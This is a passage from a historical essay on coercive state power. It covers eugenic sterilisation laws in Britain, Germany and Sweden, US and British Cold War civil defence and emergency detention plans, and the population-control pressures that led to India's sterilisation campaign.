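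Fisher used the complexity of heredity to argue that eugenics would work faster. The physician and geneticist Lionel Penrose, who succeeded him as Galton Professor of Eugenics at University College London, argued the reverse with some of Fisher's own methods. In 1918 Fisher had shown how to divide the variation in a trait by cause, and had attributed very little of it to the environment. Penrose applied this approach to mental disability. He found that the resemblance between parents and children was too weak for heredity to be the overriding cause, and that shared homes might explain some of that resemblance. In his survey of patients at Colchester, published in 1938, he traced their disabilities to many different causes.

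Penrose's work badly damaged the scientific case for eugenics, but it came seven years after Parliament had rejected sterilisation, so it cannot explain the vote. It also did not stop the programmes in other countries, several of which continued for decades after 1945. Fisher never gave up his belief in eugenics. In 1948 he wrote a reference for Otmar von Verschuer, a geneticist who had worked with the Nazi regime, and said that the Nazis had sincerely wished to benefit the German "racial stock" by eliminating "manifest defectives". Some critics read this as support for coercion. Bodmer and colleagues disagree, because Fisher had consistently said that sterilisation should be voluntary.

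Geneticists also had a chance to object as a profession. In 1934 a member of the Genetical Society, Britain's association of geneticists, wanted it to reply to a Nazi official who had defined Jews by their percentage of "Jewish blood". The society's president, J. B. S. Haldane, opposed the Nazis but feared that a protest would split the members. They voted ten to five against letting their committee comment on claims about heredity in the press.

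### Two refusals in Britain

After lobbying by the Society, Parliament had already given eugenicists one coercive law, the Mental Deficiency Act of 1913. It let officials confine people they judged feeble-minded in institutions indefinitely. Parliament's later refusal protected these people from surgery but did not release them.

In July 1931, the Labour MP Archibald Church asked the Commons for permission to introduce the Society's sterilisation bill. The bill applied only to people certified as mentally defective, and required the consent of the patient and the family as well as official medical approval. The Commons refused by 167 votes to 89. Labour members cast 130 of the votes against. Without them the bill would have passed this first stage, though as a backbencher's bill it would still have had little chance of becoming law.

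Some opponents doubted that people classed as mentally deficient could give real consent. Others saw the bill as an attack on the working class. Carlos Blacker, the Society's general secretary, denied this, but a letter he wrote soon afterwards suggests that these opponents were right to suspect a wider plan. He wrote it to a man with an inherited deformity of the hands and feet. Members of the Society's council had paid for the man's sterilisation, and Blacker told him that the bill had always been the "thin end of a wedge", to be followed by a law covering people with other hereditary conditions. Blacker had a reason to say so, because he wanted the man to lend his name to a letter Blacker had drafted for the newspapers.

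Labour's votes cannot explain why Britain still passed no sterilisation law after the general election of October 1931, which reduced the party from 287 seats to 52. In 1934 a government committee under Laurence Brock, with Fisher as a member, rejected compulsory sterilisation but unanimously recommended a voluntary law, covering people with mental disorders or serious inherited disabilities and people believed to be carriers. Two doctors would have to consider each case. If a patient could not give reasonable consent, a parent or guardian could give it instead, so even this voluntary law would have allowed surgery on people who had not agreed to it. The government had a huge majority and could have passed the proposal, but never did.

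Religious opposition probably made ministers more cautious. Pope Pius XI had condemned eugenic sterilisation in December 1930, which gave Catholic voters clear instructions. *Christianity and Eugenics* cites the historian Marius Turda, who observed that eugenicists clashed most with religious groups when they sought laws on matters churches had traditionally governed, such as marriage. Protestants were more divided. W. R. Inge, the Anglican dean of St Paul's Cathedral, praised eugenics as a religious duty but called sterilisation mutilation.

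Existing law also held doctors back, because it clearly allowed sterilisation only for the sake of the patient's own health, and most surgeons would not risk any other kind in a public hospital. In Indiana and Virginia, by contrast, doctors had started operating first and obtained legal protection later. Some British surgeons would still operate privately for a fee, which the Society sometimes arranged or paid for. Aylward and McGuire found 47 enquiries about sterilisation in its files for 1930 to 1936, some from people who simply wanted reliable birth control. Because no law let it compel anyone, the Society could only help people who asked for the operation.

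### Manitoba, Germany and Sweden

In 1933 the legislature of Manitoba, in Canada, removed a sterilisation clause from a mental deficiency bill by a single vote. Alberta had passed a sterilisation law in 1928, and British Columbia passed one in 1933. Catholics campaigned against Manitoba's clause, and their opposition may well have decided the result. But anything else that changed one member's mind could also have decided it, so the vote is poor evidence that Manitoba had stronger safeguards than the other two provinces.

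In 1932, while Germany was still a democracy, Prussian health officials drafted a sterilisation law that required the patient's consent. Hitler became chancellor in January 1933, and by spring his cabinet could make laws without parliament. On 14 July it approved compulsory sterilisation and banned every party except the Nazis, so no other party remained that could vote against the law. The Catholic Church could still affect the timing, and the government delayed publishing the law until it had signed a treaty with the Vatican.

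The law covered conditions including "congenital feeble-mindedness", schizophrenia, epilepsy, hereditary blindness and deafness, and severe alcoholism. Doctors and heads of institutions applied for sterilisations to new hereditary health courts, each made up of a judge and two doctors. Patients could appeal to a higher court, but if they lost, the police could take them to hospital by force. The courts approved most applications, and surgeons sterilised about 400,000 people under the law. Like Virginia's law, it provided hearings and appeals that rarely stopped an operation, and German patients had no free press or opposition party to turn to. In 1939 the regime began killing disabled patients.

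In his 1936 lecture, Huxley expected many people to defend Germany's measures, "even if some of them be crude and unscientific", and warned that a society that drifted into overpopulation and war would harm its heredity in the long run.

Sweden is harder to explain, because it had free elections and opposition parties throughout. Parliament passed a sterilisation law in 1934 and extended it in 1941, and by 1975 doctors had sterilised about 63,000 people, more than nine in ten of them women. In a population of roughly seven million, that was about 9 people per 1,000, compared with about 6 in Germany. The comparison is rough, because the Swedish programme lasted forty years and many of the women wanted the operation. But the laws permitted surgery without consent on people the authorities considered incapable of giving it. Others agreed because officials had made sterilisation a condition of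 leaving an institution or having an abortion.

Sweden had very few Catholics, and its counterpart to the Labour Party, the Social Democrats, supported the 1934 sterilization law and were in government when it passed. British Labour members had distrusted a bill that came from a society of professional people and applied mainly to the poor. The Social Democrats were building a welfare state that they expected to run, so they had less reason to fear how officials would use the power to sterilize.

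## Civil defence against nuclear war: standing powers and public refusal, 1950 to 1986

Nuclear weapons could have destroyed Britain or the United States, whereas the decay that eugenicists feared never came. In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll spread radioactive fallout over 7,000 square miles of the Pacific. The Federal Highway Administration's *Civil Defense, 1955*, a history of plans to evacuate American cities by road, quotes the *New York Times* as reporting that the same fallout on land would have killed almost everyone in the open across an area the size of New Jersey.

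Civil defence, the effort to protect civilians from nuclear attack, relied mostly on persuasion. Both governments printed leaflets, trained volunteers and sounded sirens, and in most places people could ignore them without penalty. The lasting gain in government power came from American emergency laws that presidents never invoked and presidential orders that the public never saw. These powers are hard to judge because the laws were never used, so there are no victims to count, and the public could not refuse orders it did not know about.

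### The civil defence law and its emergency title

Congress passed the Federal Civil Defense Act during the first winter of the Korean War, and President Truman signed it in January 1951. The Act left the main responsibility for civil defence with the states, which would receive federal matching grants. Title III created an emergency power to act outside ordinary procedure when a danger is declared.

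The emergency powers that the U.S. Congress (1951) enacted became available only if the president or both houses of Congress found that an attack on the country "has occurred or is anticipated" and that national safety required the powers. "Anticipated" set a low bar when officials were planning every day for an attack.

Once the trigger was met, the federal civil defence administrator could seize buildings, land and supplies without regard to the limits in existing law. He could also hire staff outside the civil service rules and direct the relief work of other agencies, and nobody could sue the government for resulting deaths or injuries. But owners kept their right to fair compensation, and the administrator had to report every three months to Congress, which could end the emergency by a vote that the president could not veto. Title III also had a sunset clause, under which its powers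 would end on 30 June 1954 unless they were renewed.

This law let the administrator take a person's warehouse, but his listed powers did not include forcing its owner to work or leave town. Truman's and Eisenhower's officials looked elsewhere for that kind of authority.

### A detention law too mild for the FBI

In September 1950 Congress passed the Internal Security Act over Truman's veto. Its second title, the Emergency Detention Act, let the president declare an "internal security emergency" in the event of an invasion, a declared war or an insurrection in aid of a foreign enemy. The government could then detain anyone it had reasonable grounds to believe would probably commit espionage or sabotage.

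The idea came from liberal senators. According to *The Legal Legacy of Japanese American Internment*, they thought the government would detain suspected subversives in a crisis whatever the law said, and they wanted rules to protect those people. They took the wartime internment of Japanese Americans as their model. Detainees would get a hearing and could appeal to a review board and then to the courts. But the Congressional Research Service notes that the attorney general could withhold any information that would identify the government's agents, so a detainee might never learn who had accused him.

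The Justice Department and the FBI already had their own plan, which Frank Church's Senate committee uncovered in the 1970s and described in *Domestic Intelligence in the Cold War Era*. In 1946 the FBI told the attorney general that it had secretly compiled an index of "potentially dangerous" people. The department drew up a plan to arrest them in an emergency and suspend habeas corpus, the right to have a court examine one's imprisonment. Officials chose not to ask Congress for a law because the request "would only bring on a loud and acrimonious discussion".

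After Congress passed a law anyway, Attorney General J. Howard McGrath told the FBI to disregard it and carry on with the earlier plan. FBI officials agreed that letting detainees go to court would destroy their programme. The secret plan also used broader standards than the law, and relied on one master warrant for all arrests. Two later attorneys general endorsed the decision, and nobody told Congress.

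The index held about 26,000 names in the mid-1950s. The FBI then tightened its criteria and cut the list to 12,870 by 1958, but it moved many of the dropped names to a second list without telling the Justice Department. From 1960 the second list, by then called the Reserve Index, also covered teachers, union organisers, journalists, lawyers and doctors whom the FBI considered influential and likely to help subversives. It included the novelist Norman Mailer and a professor who had merely praised the Soviet Union to his class.

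The government also prepared camps. *Significance of the Emergency Detention Act in Postwar Civil Liberties* cites 1952 testimony that the department was spending $750,000 a year to maintain camps for up to 15,000 people. They stayed on standby until 1957 and never held anyone.

The hearings and appeals that the liberal senators wrote into the law as safeguards failed, because the people who would have carried out the arrests had secretly decided to ignore them. The people on the index stayed out of the camps because there was no war with the Soviet Union and no president ever declared an internal security emergency.

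### Operation Alert and the orders that followed

On 15 June 1955 the Federal Civil Defense Administration staged Operation Alert, an exercise that assumed nuclear attacks on 61 cities in the United States and its territories. Officials estimated that such attacks would kill 5 million people, injure almost 5 million and leave 10 million homeless. President Eisenhower left Washington for a secret site in Virginia and signed a mock proclamation of civil defence emergency in his car on the way.

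Eisenhower then went beyond the Civil Defense Act and proclaimed martial law nationwide. Three weeks later, in *The President's News Conference* (Eisenhower, 1955), he explained that he had refused to hear the scenario in advance because he wanted to decide in the "proper atmosphere of emergency". Officials had suddenly told him that 53 major cities lay destroyed or badly damaged and that survivors were fleeing. He had seen "no recourse except to take charge instantly", since even Congress would need some hours to reassemble.

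In the exercise, a president who disliked federal coercion had suspended ordinary government within hours of an imagined catastrophe. At the same press conference he said that Washington could not evacuate a city by edict, "because we don't move in that way". He seems to have been uneasy about what he had done. He had asked the attorney general to search the country's history for whatever would "do the least violence to our form of Government", and he thought the public could probably see the answer.

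Charles Fairman, a law professor at Harvard, told a congressional subcommittee that the proclamation had been a mistake. According to The Harvard Crimson's *Fairman Asks for Wartime Law Plan*, he thought officials had realised at the last moment that existing law would not let the president take control, and had drafted it hastily. He wanted Congress to legislate in advance, so that any military government would operate under rules Congress had set.

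The executive branch prepared its own documents instead. A top-secret cabinet paper of March 1956, the White House's *Emergency Action Papers* (1956), concluded that the president needed orders ready to sign, and told each department to identify actions of "supreme national importance". By October a lawyer at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) was reviewing three draft proclamations. According to the CIA's *Operation Alert Documents No. 1, 2, and 3* (1956), the third would have let the civil defence administrator require the "voluntary and involuntary services of all persons" outside the armed forces, and move them wherever he needed them. The lawyer did not object to forced labour as such, but advised getting the draft changed to exempt CIA staff.

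Other plans combined such orders with the FBI's index. In April 1956, officials from each department attended a briefing on Plan C, which MuckRock's *The top secret Cold War countermeasure* describes using released files. Under the plan, once war with the Soviet Union seemed imminent, the government would declare martial law and immediately detain 12,949 people.

These drafts, which became known as Presidential Emergency Action Documents, were part of planning for continuity of government, which means keeping the state working after an attack on the capital. The Brennan Center, a legal research institute at New York University, has inferred from related papers that past versions suspended habeas corpus, authorised searches under a general warrant and allowed censorship of the news. There were 56 of these documents in 2017. The government has never released one, and the Brennan Center has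 found no evidence that the government has shown them to the relevant committees of Congress.

Eisenhower's reason for taking charge in the exercise was that Congress could not meet in time. To address that problem, the government later built a bunker with 800 beds for Congress under the Greenbrier, a resort hotel in West Virginia, and kept it secret until a reporter revealed it in 1992. The reporter's sources doubted that members could have reached the bunker in time or would have gone without their families. The idea was still sound, because a legislature that can meet after an attack weakens the case for rule by one person.

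### What the shelter experts wanted

The specialists who gave the most alarming public warnings did not write these orders, and they asked mostly for money and concrete. Many of them worked at the RAND Corporation, a California research institute that depended largely on Air Force contracts. Herman Kahn, a physicist there, led a study of civil defence in 1957 and 1958 and became the best-known advocate of preparing to survive a nuclear war.

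In 1957 Eisenhower asked a committee of scientists, businessmen and former officials to assess a proposal for a national shelter system. H. Rowan Gaither, a lawyer who chaired RAND's board, led the committee until he fell ill. Its report reached the president that November, a month after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite. The committee wanted about $19 billion for military measures, above all to protect American bombers and build more missiles. It gave fallout shelters a lower priority but proposed spending up to $25 billion on them over several years, about a third of the federal budget for 1957.

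Eisenhower refused the shelters. He reportedly told his advisers that there would not be enough bulldozers to scrape the bodies off the streets, and he preferred to spend money on preventing war. He also worried that the cost of permanent preparation would turn the country into a garrison state. His government advised householders on building their own shelters, and paid for research and a few prototypes.

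Part of the committee's warning was wrong. The committee said that Soviet missiles might be able to destroy American bombers on the ground by 1959, but satellite photographs in 1961 showed that the Soviet Union had only a handful of long-range launchers. The danger from Soviet bombs was still real, and it grew over the next two decades.

Congress was even less willing to pay. It gave President Truman roughly a tenth of what he requested for civil defence between 1951 and 1953. During the Berlin crisis of 1961 it approved Kennedy's request for $207 million, most of it to find and stock shelter space in existing buildings. The following year Kennedy asked for $695 million and got less than a fifth of it. These were decisions about spending, and neither the Gaither committee nor Kennedy had asked for power to force anyone into a shelter.

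### The case for planning

Kahn's argument in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) starts from the fact that some terrible outcomes are much worse than others. The possible wars he set out ranged from 2 million American deaths and a one-year recovery to 160 million deaths and a recovery lasting a century. Most people recoiled from all of these wars equally. Kahn thought this was a moral mistake, because turning the deadliest war into the least deadly would save 158 million lives.

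The physics of fallout supported him up to a point. Fallout loses its strength quickly, roughly according to the rule

R(t) = R₁ / t^1.2

where R₁ is the radiation rate one hour after the explosion and R(t) is the rate after t hours. The rate falls to about a tenth after seven hours, a hundredth after two days and a thousandth after two weeks.

Suppose, for illustration, that the rate after one hour is 1,000 roentgens an hour. Someone who stayed in the open from then until the end of the second week would receive about 3,400 roentgens, several times a fatal dose. A basement that blocked all but a fortieth of the radiation, the standard the American government later set for public shelters, would reduce the total to about 86, which nearly everyone would survive. After two weeks the rate outside would be below 1 roentgen an hour, and people could begin to go out for short periods. Two weeks'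 supplies and a good cellar could save a family a hundred miles downwind of a target.

The argument is much weaker for people in the target cities, because a fallout shelter gives little protection against blast or fire. Kahn's estimates of recovery also assumed that enough farms, factories and officials would survive to rebuild the economy. Critics worried that leaders who believed their country could survive a nuclear war would be more willing to risk one. Kahn partly agreed. He wanted the Soviet Union to believe that America might strike first if Soviet forces attacked Western Europe, and he thought nobody would believe such a threat from a country with no protection for its own people.

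### Fantasy documents

*Mission Improbable* (1999), by the sociologist Lee Clarke, is a useful account of how such planning goes wrong. Clarke studied plans for oil spills, nuclear power station accidents and nuclear war, and called some of them "fantasy documents", meaning plans for disasters so large or unfamiliar that nobody knows how to control them. They have little value as instructions, but they reassure the public, and often the planners, that someone is in charge. Planners make them plausible by comparing the disaster with something people have handled before, as when they liken evacuating a city under nuclear threat to evacuating a coast before a hurricane.

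In 1955 a committee appointed by New York's mayor estimated that trains, subways and ferries could take 1 million people out of the worst danger zones in an hour. Another 4 million would have to leave by road, but the roads, probably congested, might carry only 1 million. That would leave 3 million people, 37 per cent of the city, to escape on foot. Val Peterson, the federal civil defence administrator, still thought evacuation the only practical answer, "even if in the process you may kill some of them". In the same month the governor of Massachusetts complained that the federal government had not told the states whether a raincoat gave better protection from fallout than a cloth coat.

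Clarke's criticism and Kahn's argument are compatible because they apply to different claims. Advice to stay in a cellar for two weeks is based on measurements and requires little from the government, whereas a plan to empty New York in an hour would have needed roads the city did not have and warning that nobody could promise. Evacuation plans of this kind also do more to justify emergency powers, since only a powerful authority could attempt them.

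### Refusing to take cover

New York was one of the few places where an ordinary person could be jailed under civil defence law. In 1955 the state made it an offence to fail to take cover during an Operation Alert drill, with a maximum penalty, according to PBS, of a $500 fine and a year in jail. Although it lasted only ten minutes a year, this was coercion by the test used earlier in this history, which looks at what happens to a person who refuses.

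At the first opportunity, when the sirens sounded on 15 June 1955, twenty-seven pacifists refused to take shelter and stayed on the benches in City Hall Park in front of reporters. One of them was Dorothy Day, a founder of the Catholic Worker movement, which ran houses for the poor. In their leaflet, quoted in the Zinn Education Project's *June 15, 1955*, they refused an order "to pretend, to evacuate, to hide", saying "there is no defense in atomic warfare". The police arrested them all, and a court gave them suspended sentences. Day and others came back each year, and some served up to thirty days in jail.

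The protest grew in 1960, when two young mothers, Mary Sharmat and Janice Smith, organised other parents. About 500 people stood in the park that May, many with children and toys, and the police arrested about two dozen of them. In 1961 about 2,500 people came, and the police arrested about 50. The police had arrested every protester in 1955 but only about one in fifty in 1961, so the law no longer frightened many people. The government never held another Operation Alert.

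The protests probably helped to end the drills, but the drills were already failing because few people took them seriously. Many people outside New York had never cooperated. During the 1955 drill most pedestrians in Philadelphia kept walking, and in Atlanta nearly everyone except government workers ignored the sirens. The civil defence director in Peoria, Illinois, declined to make his volunteers take a day off to "run around with arm bands on". An official in Washington called the exercise a show and lost his job. Kennedy was also moving civil defence from evacuation to shelters, and in 1961 he gave most of the work to the Defense Department.

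### Towns that would not move and councils that would not play

Evacuation returned in the late 1970s as "crisis relocation". If war seemed likely, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) would ask about 150 million people, roughly two-thirds of the population, to leave some 400 high-risk areas for small towns and the countryside. The plan needed several days of warning. In 1982 President Reagan proposed a civil defence programme of $4.2 billion over seven years, with crisis relocation at its centre.

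FEMA needed local governments to write the detailed plans, and many refused. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, was among the first. The plan would have sent residents to Greenfield, a much smaller town in the west of the state. The council instead sent households a booklet about the effects of nuclear weapons, and argued that preventing war was the only protection. Boulder County, Colorado, also rejected its plan, as did many other cities and counties over the next three years.

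Doctors also refused to cooperate, an example of the first section's point that a profession can withhold the endorsement a programme needs. In 1980 the Defense Department asked civilian hospitals to set aside 50,000 beds for soldiers wounded in a large war overseas. The staff of several hospitals declined because they thought such a war would probably become nuclear, and that taking part would suggest medicine could cope. Physicians for Social Responsibility, a doctors' group opposed to nuclear weapons, made the same argument against crisis relocation. Two of the group's supporters, Jennifer Leaning and Langley Keyes, edited a book-length critique, *The Counterfeit Ark* (1984).

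Congress refused most of the extra money that Reagan wanted, and FEMA abandoned crisis relocation in 1985. Local refusal worked well because the Civil Defense Act put the main responsibility on the states and their localities, and left the federal government no means of overruling them. A mayor who refused to write a plan broke no law. The refusals could also have done harm, because in a crisis many people would have fled the cities anyway, and the towns that received them would not have been prepared to feed or shelter them.

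British councils had less freedom, since the Civil Defence Act of 1948 let ministers impose duties on them. In 1954 Coventry's council abolished its civil defence committee because it thought precautions useless against a hydrogen bomb. The government sent in commissioners to do the work and charged the city for it.

The next revolt was much larger. In 1980 the government published *Protect and Survive*, a booklet that told families how to make a shelter from doors and cushions, and Manchester declared itself a nuclear-free zone. More than a hundred councils followed over the next two years. The Home Office, the ministry in charge of civil defence, planned a national exercise called Hard Rock for the autumn of 1982, in which local authorities would practise governing after a nuclear attack. About twenty of the fifty-four county authorities in England and Wales, most of them under Labour control,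 refused to take part or would do only the minimum. In July the government postponed the exercise indefinitely, because without a third of the country it would have been a poor test of national government.

After the councils stopped the exercise, ministers changed the law. The Civil Defence (General Local Authority Functions) Regulations 1983 required county councils to make war plans, train staff, provide emergency control centres and take part in exercises when ministers told them to. The regulations put no new duty on the public, but they removed the safeguard that had worked in 1982, because a council that refused again would be breaking the law and could expect the government to appoint commissioners, as it had in Coventry.

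Ministers found it harder to make unwilling councils do the work well. Some moved slowly, and the Greater London Council used the duty to plan as a reason to pay scientists to study what an attack would do to the capital. Their 1986 report concluded that civil defence could do little for Londoners in a heavy attack. The British Medical Association had already found in 1983 that the health service could not treat the casualties from a single one-megaton bomb. Another law in 1986 let councils use their civil defence staff and equipment for floods and industrial accidents, which gave even hostile councils a reason to maintain them.

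In Britain, as in America, the most severe powers existed only as drafts. In *The Secret State* (2002), the historian Peter Hennessy describes an emergency powers bill drafted for Parliament to pass in the last days before a war. It would have let regional commissioners govern what was left of the country. The councillors who refused to take part in Hard Rock could not read that bill or vote on it.

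### How well Congress repaired the law

Congress ended two of the powers created in 1950. It let the emergency title of the Civil Defense Act expire after extending it five times, in 1954, 1958, 1962, 1966 and 1970. The United States Code's *Civil Defense* (2014) records that the title lapsed on 30 June 1974. The sunset clause had worked, but twenty years later than the original law provided.

The emergency detention law had no expiry date, so people had to campaign for its repeal. Black and student radicals had begun to fear the camps in the late 1960s, but Congress paid attention only when Japanese Americans took up the cause. Small activist groups started the campaign, and the Japanese American Citizens League led it from 1967, according to the Densho Encyclopedia's *Repeal of Title II of the Internal Security Act of 1950*. The League's members could describe what American detention camps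 had been like. *Repeal of the Emergency Detention Act* reports that by the time of the hearings even the Justice Department favoured repeal, and only a few witnesses, mostly former internal security officers, wanted to keep the law.

In September 1971 Congress repealed the detention title and added a rule that "No citizen shall be imprisoned or otherwise detained" except under an Act of Congress. The repeal mattered because it removed a law that any president could have activated in a war. But it did not affect the FBI's secret list, which had never depended on that law. With the Justice Department's approval, the FBI renamed the list the Administrative Index and kept it for several more years. The Church Committee's public exposure of the programme did more to end it than the repeal did.

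The new rule also left wide room for detention. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress authorised the president to use force against those responsible. The government held Yaser Hamdi, an American citizen captured in Afghanistan, without charge. In *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld* (2004) the Supreme Court allowed this kind of detention. Four of the justices reasoned that the authorisation to use force was the Act of Congress that the rule required, although it did not mention detention. The Court also required that Hamdi be able to challenge the facts before a neutral judge or tribunal, the kind of hearing that the FBI had wanted to avoid. He never had that hearing, because the government reached an agreement with him and sent him to Saudi Arabia that October.

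The National Emergencies Act of 1976 dealt with the broader problem of emergencies that were declared and never ended. *Senate Report 93-549* stated in its foreword that the United States had been in a declared state of emergency since March 1933. Most people had forgotten that the emergencies existed, but four proclamations were still in force, one each from Presidents Roosevelt and Truman and two from President Nixon. Together they activated 470 provisions of federal law.

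The 1976 law ended the special powers from those four emergencies and set rules for new ones. The president must now announce an emergency publicly and name the laws he intends to use. Each emergency ends after a year unless he renews it. Congress can vote to end one, and the law required both houses to consider doing so every six months. However, the law did not define an emergency or require the president to prove that one existed. It also left the powers themselves in the many other laws that grant them, as The Preamble's *Forty-Eight Emergencies and Counting* explains.

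The strongest safeguard, which lasted seven years, was the right Congress had given itself to end an emergency by a vote that the president could not veto. In 1983 the Supreme Court ruled, in an immigration case, that Congress may not make binding decisions in this way. Since then Congress has needed either the president's signature or two-thirds of each house to end an emergency. In 2019 both houses voted to end the emergency that President Trump had declared at the Mexican border, and he vetoed the resolution. For more than forty years, neither house had held the six-monthly reviews that the law required.

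Presidents now routinely renew national emergencies each year. The oldest emergency in the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026) dates from November 1979, during the Iran hostage crisis, and the president last renewed it in November 2025. The Preamble reports forty-eight emergencies in force, compared with the four that shocked the Senate in 1973.

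Most of these emergencies impose sanctions on foreign governments, companies and individuals, so they endanger people in the United States less than their number suggests. They are also public, and each names the laws it relies on, which makes them easier to challenge in court. But presidents have increasingly used emergencies for domestic policy. *President Trump is declaring national emergencies faster than any other president* (Lonsdorf, 2025) lists declarations about the southern border, energy and the economy, which Trump used to build the border wall, promote fossil fuels and set tariffs.

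The 1976 law applies to the secret presidential orders only where they rely on powers that Congress has granted for emergencies. The Brennan Center reports that some early drafts relied instead on the president's inherent constitutional authority, which an ordinary statute may not be able to limit. Nobody outside the executive branch can check whether the current versions still rely on that authority.

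## Population control from the first warnings to India's Emergency, 1948 to 1977

American presidents drafted severe emergency orders but signed them only in exercises, whereas India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, used her emergency powers. After she had the president proclaim an emergency in June 1975, her government jailed its opponents and censored the press. In the financial year beginning in April 1976, surgeons sterilised about 8 million people, more than a hundred times as many as American states had sterilised in seventy years. The campaign was based on a warning, by then a generation old, that population growth would outrun the food supply.

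### Two bestsellers, a council and a bomb

In 1948 the American conservationists Fairfield Osborn and William Vogt published bestsellers, *Our Plundered Planet* and *Road to Survival*, arguing that people were ruining the soil that fed them. Vogt blamed growing populations more directly than Osborn did, and favoured small payments to people who agreed to sterilisation.

Helen Epstein writes in The New York Review of Books that in the 1940s most professional demographers expected birth rates in poor countries to fall as people became richer, healthier and better educated, as had already happened in much of the West. Around 1950 they reversed the argument, saying that rapid population growth would keep poor countries poor, so births had to fall first. In 1958 the economists Ansley Coale and Edgar Hoover supported this view by projecting that if India halved its fertility within a generation,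 its income per person after thirty years would be about 40 per cent higher than if fertility did not change. Later economists largely rejected the link between slower population growth and faster economic growth.

John D. Rockefeller III founded the Population Council in New York in 1952 to pay for research and advise governments. Frederick Osborn, Fairfield's cousin and a former president of the American Eugenics Society, ran it in its early years. In 1954 the businessman Hugh Moore began distributing a pamphlet called *The Population Bomb*, which eventually reached more than two million copies.

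Paul Ehrlich, a Stanford biologist who studied butterflies, borrowed Moore's title for *The Population Bomb* (1968), which he wrote with his wife Anne. He wrote that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death" whatever anyone did, and that only population control could prevent worse. He hoped that incentives and penalties would be enough in the United States, but wanted control "by compulsion if voluntary methods fail", and he wanted the US government to push other countries into similar programmes.

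Much of Ehrlich's case rested on doubling times. A population growing at r per cent a year doubles in roughly 70/r years, so growth of 1.9 per cent gives the 37 years he quoted for the world in 1968. Earlier doublings had taken 200 years and then 80. He calculated that 900 more years of growth at the 1968 rate would put a hundred people on every square yard of the planet, though he called it absurd to assume growth would continue that long and said the next nine years mattered more. His arithmetic was right, but the growth rate peaked at about the time he was writing.

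Ehrlich wrote that he came to understand the population problem emotionally on a hot night in Delhi, when his taxi crawled through a crowded slum. The scene was evidence of poverty more than of population size, since Paris had far more people than Delhi.

### What happened to the famines

Famines in the 1970s, including those in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and the countries south of the Sahara, killed perhaps a few million people, not hundreds of millions. The encyclopedia article *The Population Bomb* reports that the world's death rate fell from 13 per 1,000 people in 1965–74 to 10 in 1985–90, and that food per person has risen by 24 per cent even though the population has more than doubled.

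Ehrlich had underestimated crop yields. Indian farmers harvested about 12 million tonnes of wheat in 1965 and almost 24 million in 1971, thanks to new short-stemmed varieties, fertiliser and irrigation. Their wheat yield rose from about 0.9 to 1.3 tonnes per hectare. Worldwide, cereal yields roughly doubled between 1961 and 1990, while the population grew by about three-quarters. The Rockefeller and Ford foundations funded much of the population movement and much of the research behind the new crops.

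In 2009 the Ehrlichs defended the book in a journal issue marking its fortieth anniversary, mostly standing by their analysis, according to the geographer Pierre Desrochers, a critic. Ehrlich estimated that 200 to 300 million people had died of hunger and related diseases since 1968, and the couple argued that the book had, if anything, been too optimistic. But his estimate covers forty years and consists largely of deaths from chronic malnutrition, which was already killing millions of people each year when he wrote. He had predicted that deaths would rise suddenly within a decade, but death rates fell. He also cannot easily claim that his warning prevented the famines, because he had written that no crash programme could, and Indian farmers were already planting the new wheat.

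A more modest warning did help. In 1965 Lester Brown, an analyst at the US Department of Agriculture, went to India to review its farm plan and concluded from several signs that the coming harvest would fall far short. The Packer's *How an American With a Knack for Math Saved India From Famine* credits him with helping to avert a disaster. Brown predicted one harvest in one country, officials could check his figures within months, and the remedy was to send grain.

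### India's own planners and their foreign backers

Indian leaders had worried about population well before American foundations arrived. In 1940 the Congress party's planning committee, chaired by Jawaharlal Nehru, warned of "mispopulation" because the upper castes were more likely to use contraception, which was the eugenicists' fear applied to caste. The historian Gyan Prakash, in *The Prehistory of Turkman Gate*, quotes the report alongside Nehru's recommendation to improve nutrition so that poor parents would no longer need many children as insurance against infant deaths. As prime minister after independence, Nehru included family planning in the first five-year plan.

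His health minister, Rajkumari Amrit Kaur, was a follower of Gandhi and disapproved of contraception. Douglas Ensminger, who ran the Ford Foundation's Delhi office, set out to change her mind in March 1955. Before meeting her, he had arranged for Rockefeller to pay personally for two American consultants, so that they would seem to be independent experts and not agents of a foundation. When Kaur asked for expert advice, Ensminger supplied the pair, who helped write her first policy statement on population. One of them was Frank Notestein, the demographer who had done most to spread the new thinking. By 1965 a Population Council employee was hearing Indians say that their government did "whatever the Ford Foundation says" about family planning.

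President Lyndon Johnson could apply stronger pressure because India depended on cheap American grain. In 1965, drought cut India's own harvest from 89 to 72 million tons. According to The Quint, Johnson stopped renewing grain shipments automatically and approved them for a couple of months at a time, a policy that became known as the "short tether". His adviser Joseph Califano recalled that when he suggested more relief before a visit by Indira Gandhi, Johnson swore at him and said he would not waste aid on countries that refused to "deal with their own population problems".

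Population was only one of Johnson's motives. The Globalist presents the short tether mainly as pressure on India to invest in farming. In the Miller Center's *No "One-Way Deal"* (1966), a recorded telephone call, Johnson wanted conditions on aid to a government that had criticised his war in Vietnam. The U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note* on his later calls records his worry about "give-aways" when American grain stocks were low. In *Critical Indian Food Situation*, he also ordered planning for any emergency measures that might prevent mass starvation, and America shipped roughly a fifth of its wheat crop to India. In public, he asked hungry countries to spend more on "voluntary" family planning.

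Gandhi became prime minister in January 1966 and visited Washington that March. No record survives of her conversations with Johnson about population. Soon after the visit, she accepted a report on how to increase the use of intrauterine devices (IUDs), contraceptives that a doctor places in the womb. As a junior member of the previous cabinet, she had already urged the health minister to pay women who accepted IUDs. The timing suggests that the pressure worked, but she might have accepted the report without it.

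### From a birth rate to a quota

The programme moved from persuasion to force through a series of steps, most of which seemed reasonable to the officials who took them.

In the early 1960s India's government aimed to cut the birth rate from about 40 to 25 per 1,000 people by 1973. In a population of 500 million, that means 7.5 million fewer births a year. Suppose, for illustration, that each couple would otherwise have a baby every four years. To meet its goal, the government would then need about 30 million couples to stop having children, whether or not that many wanted to.

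Officials divided the number into targets for states, districts and clinics. Uttar Pradesh, the most populous state, made its family planning staff report to the district magistrates, who had to ensure that the staff met their targets. A magistrate also supervised the police, land records and famine relief, so poor villagers risked a great deal by offending the official who counted the operations.

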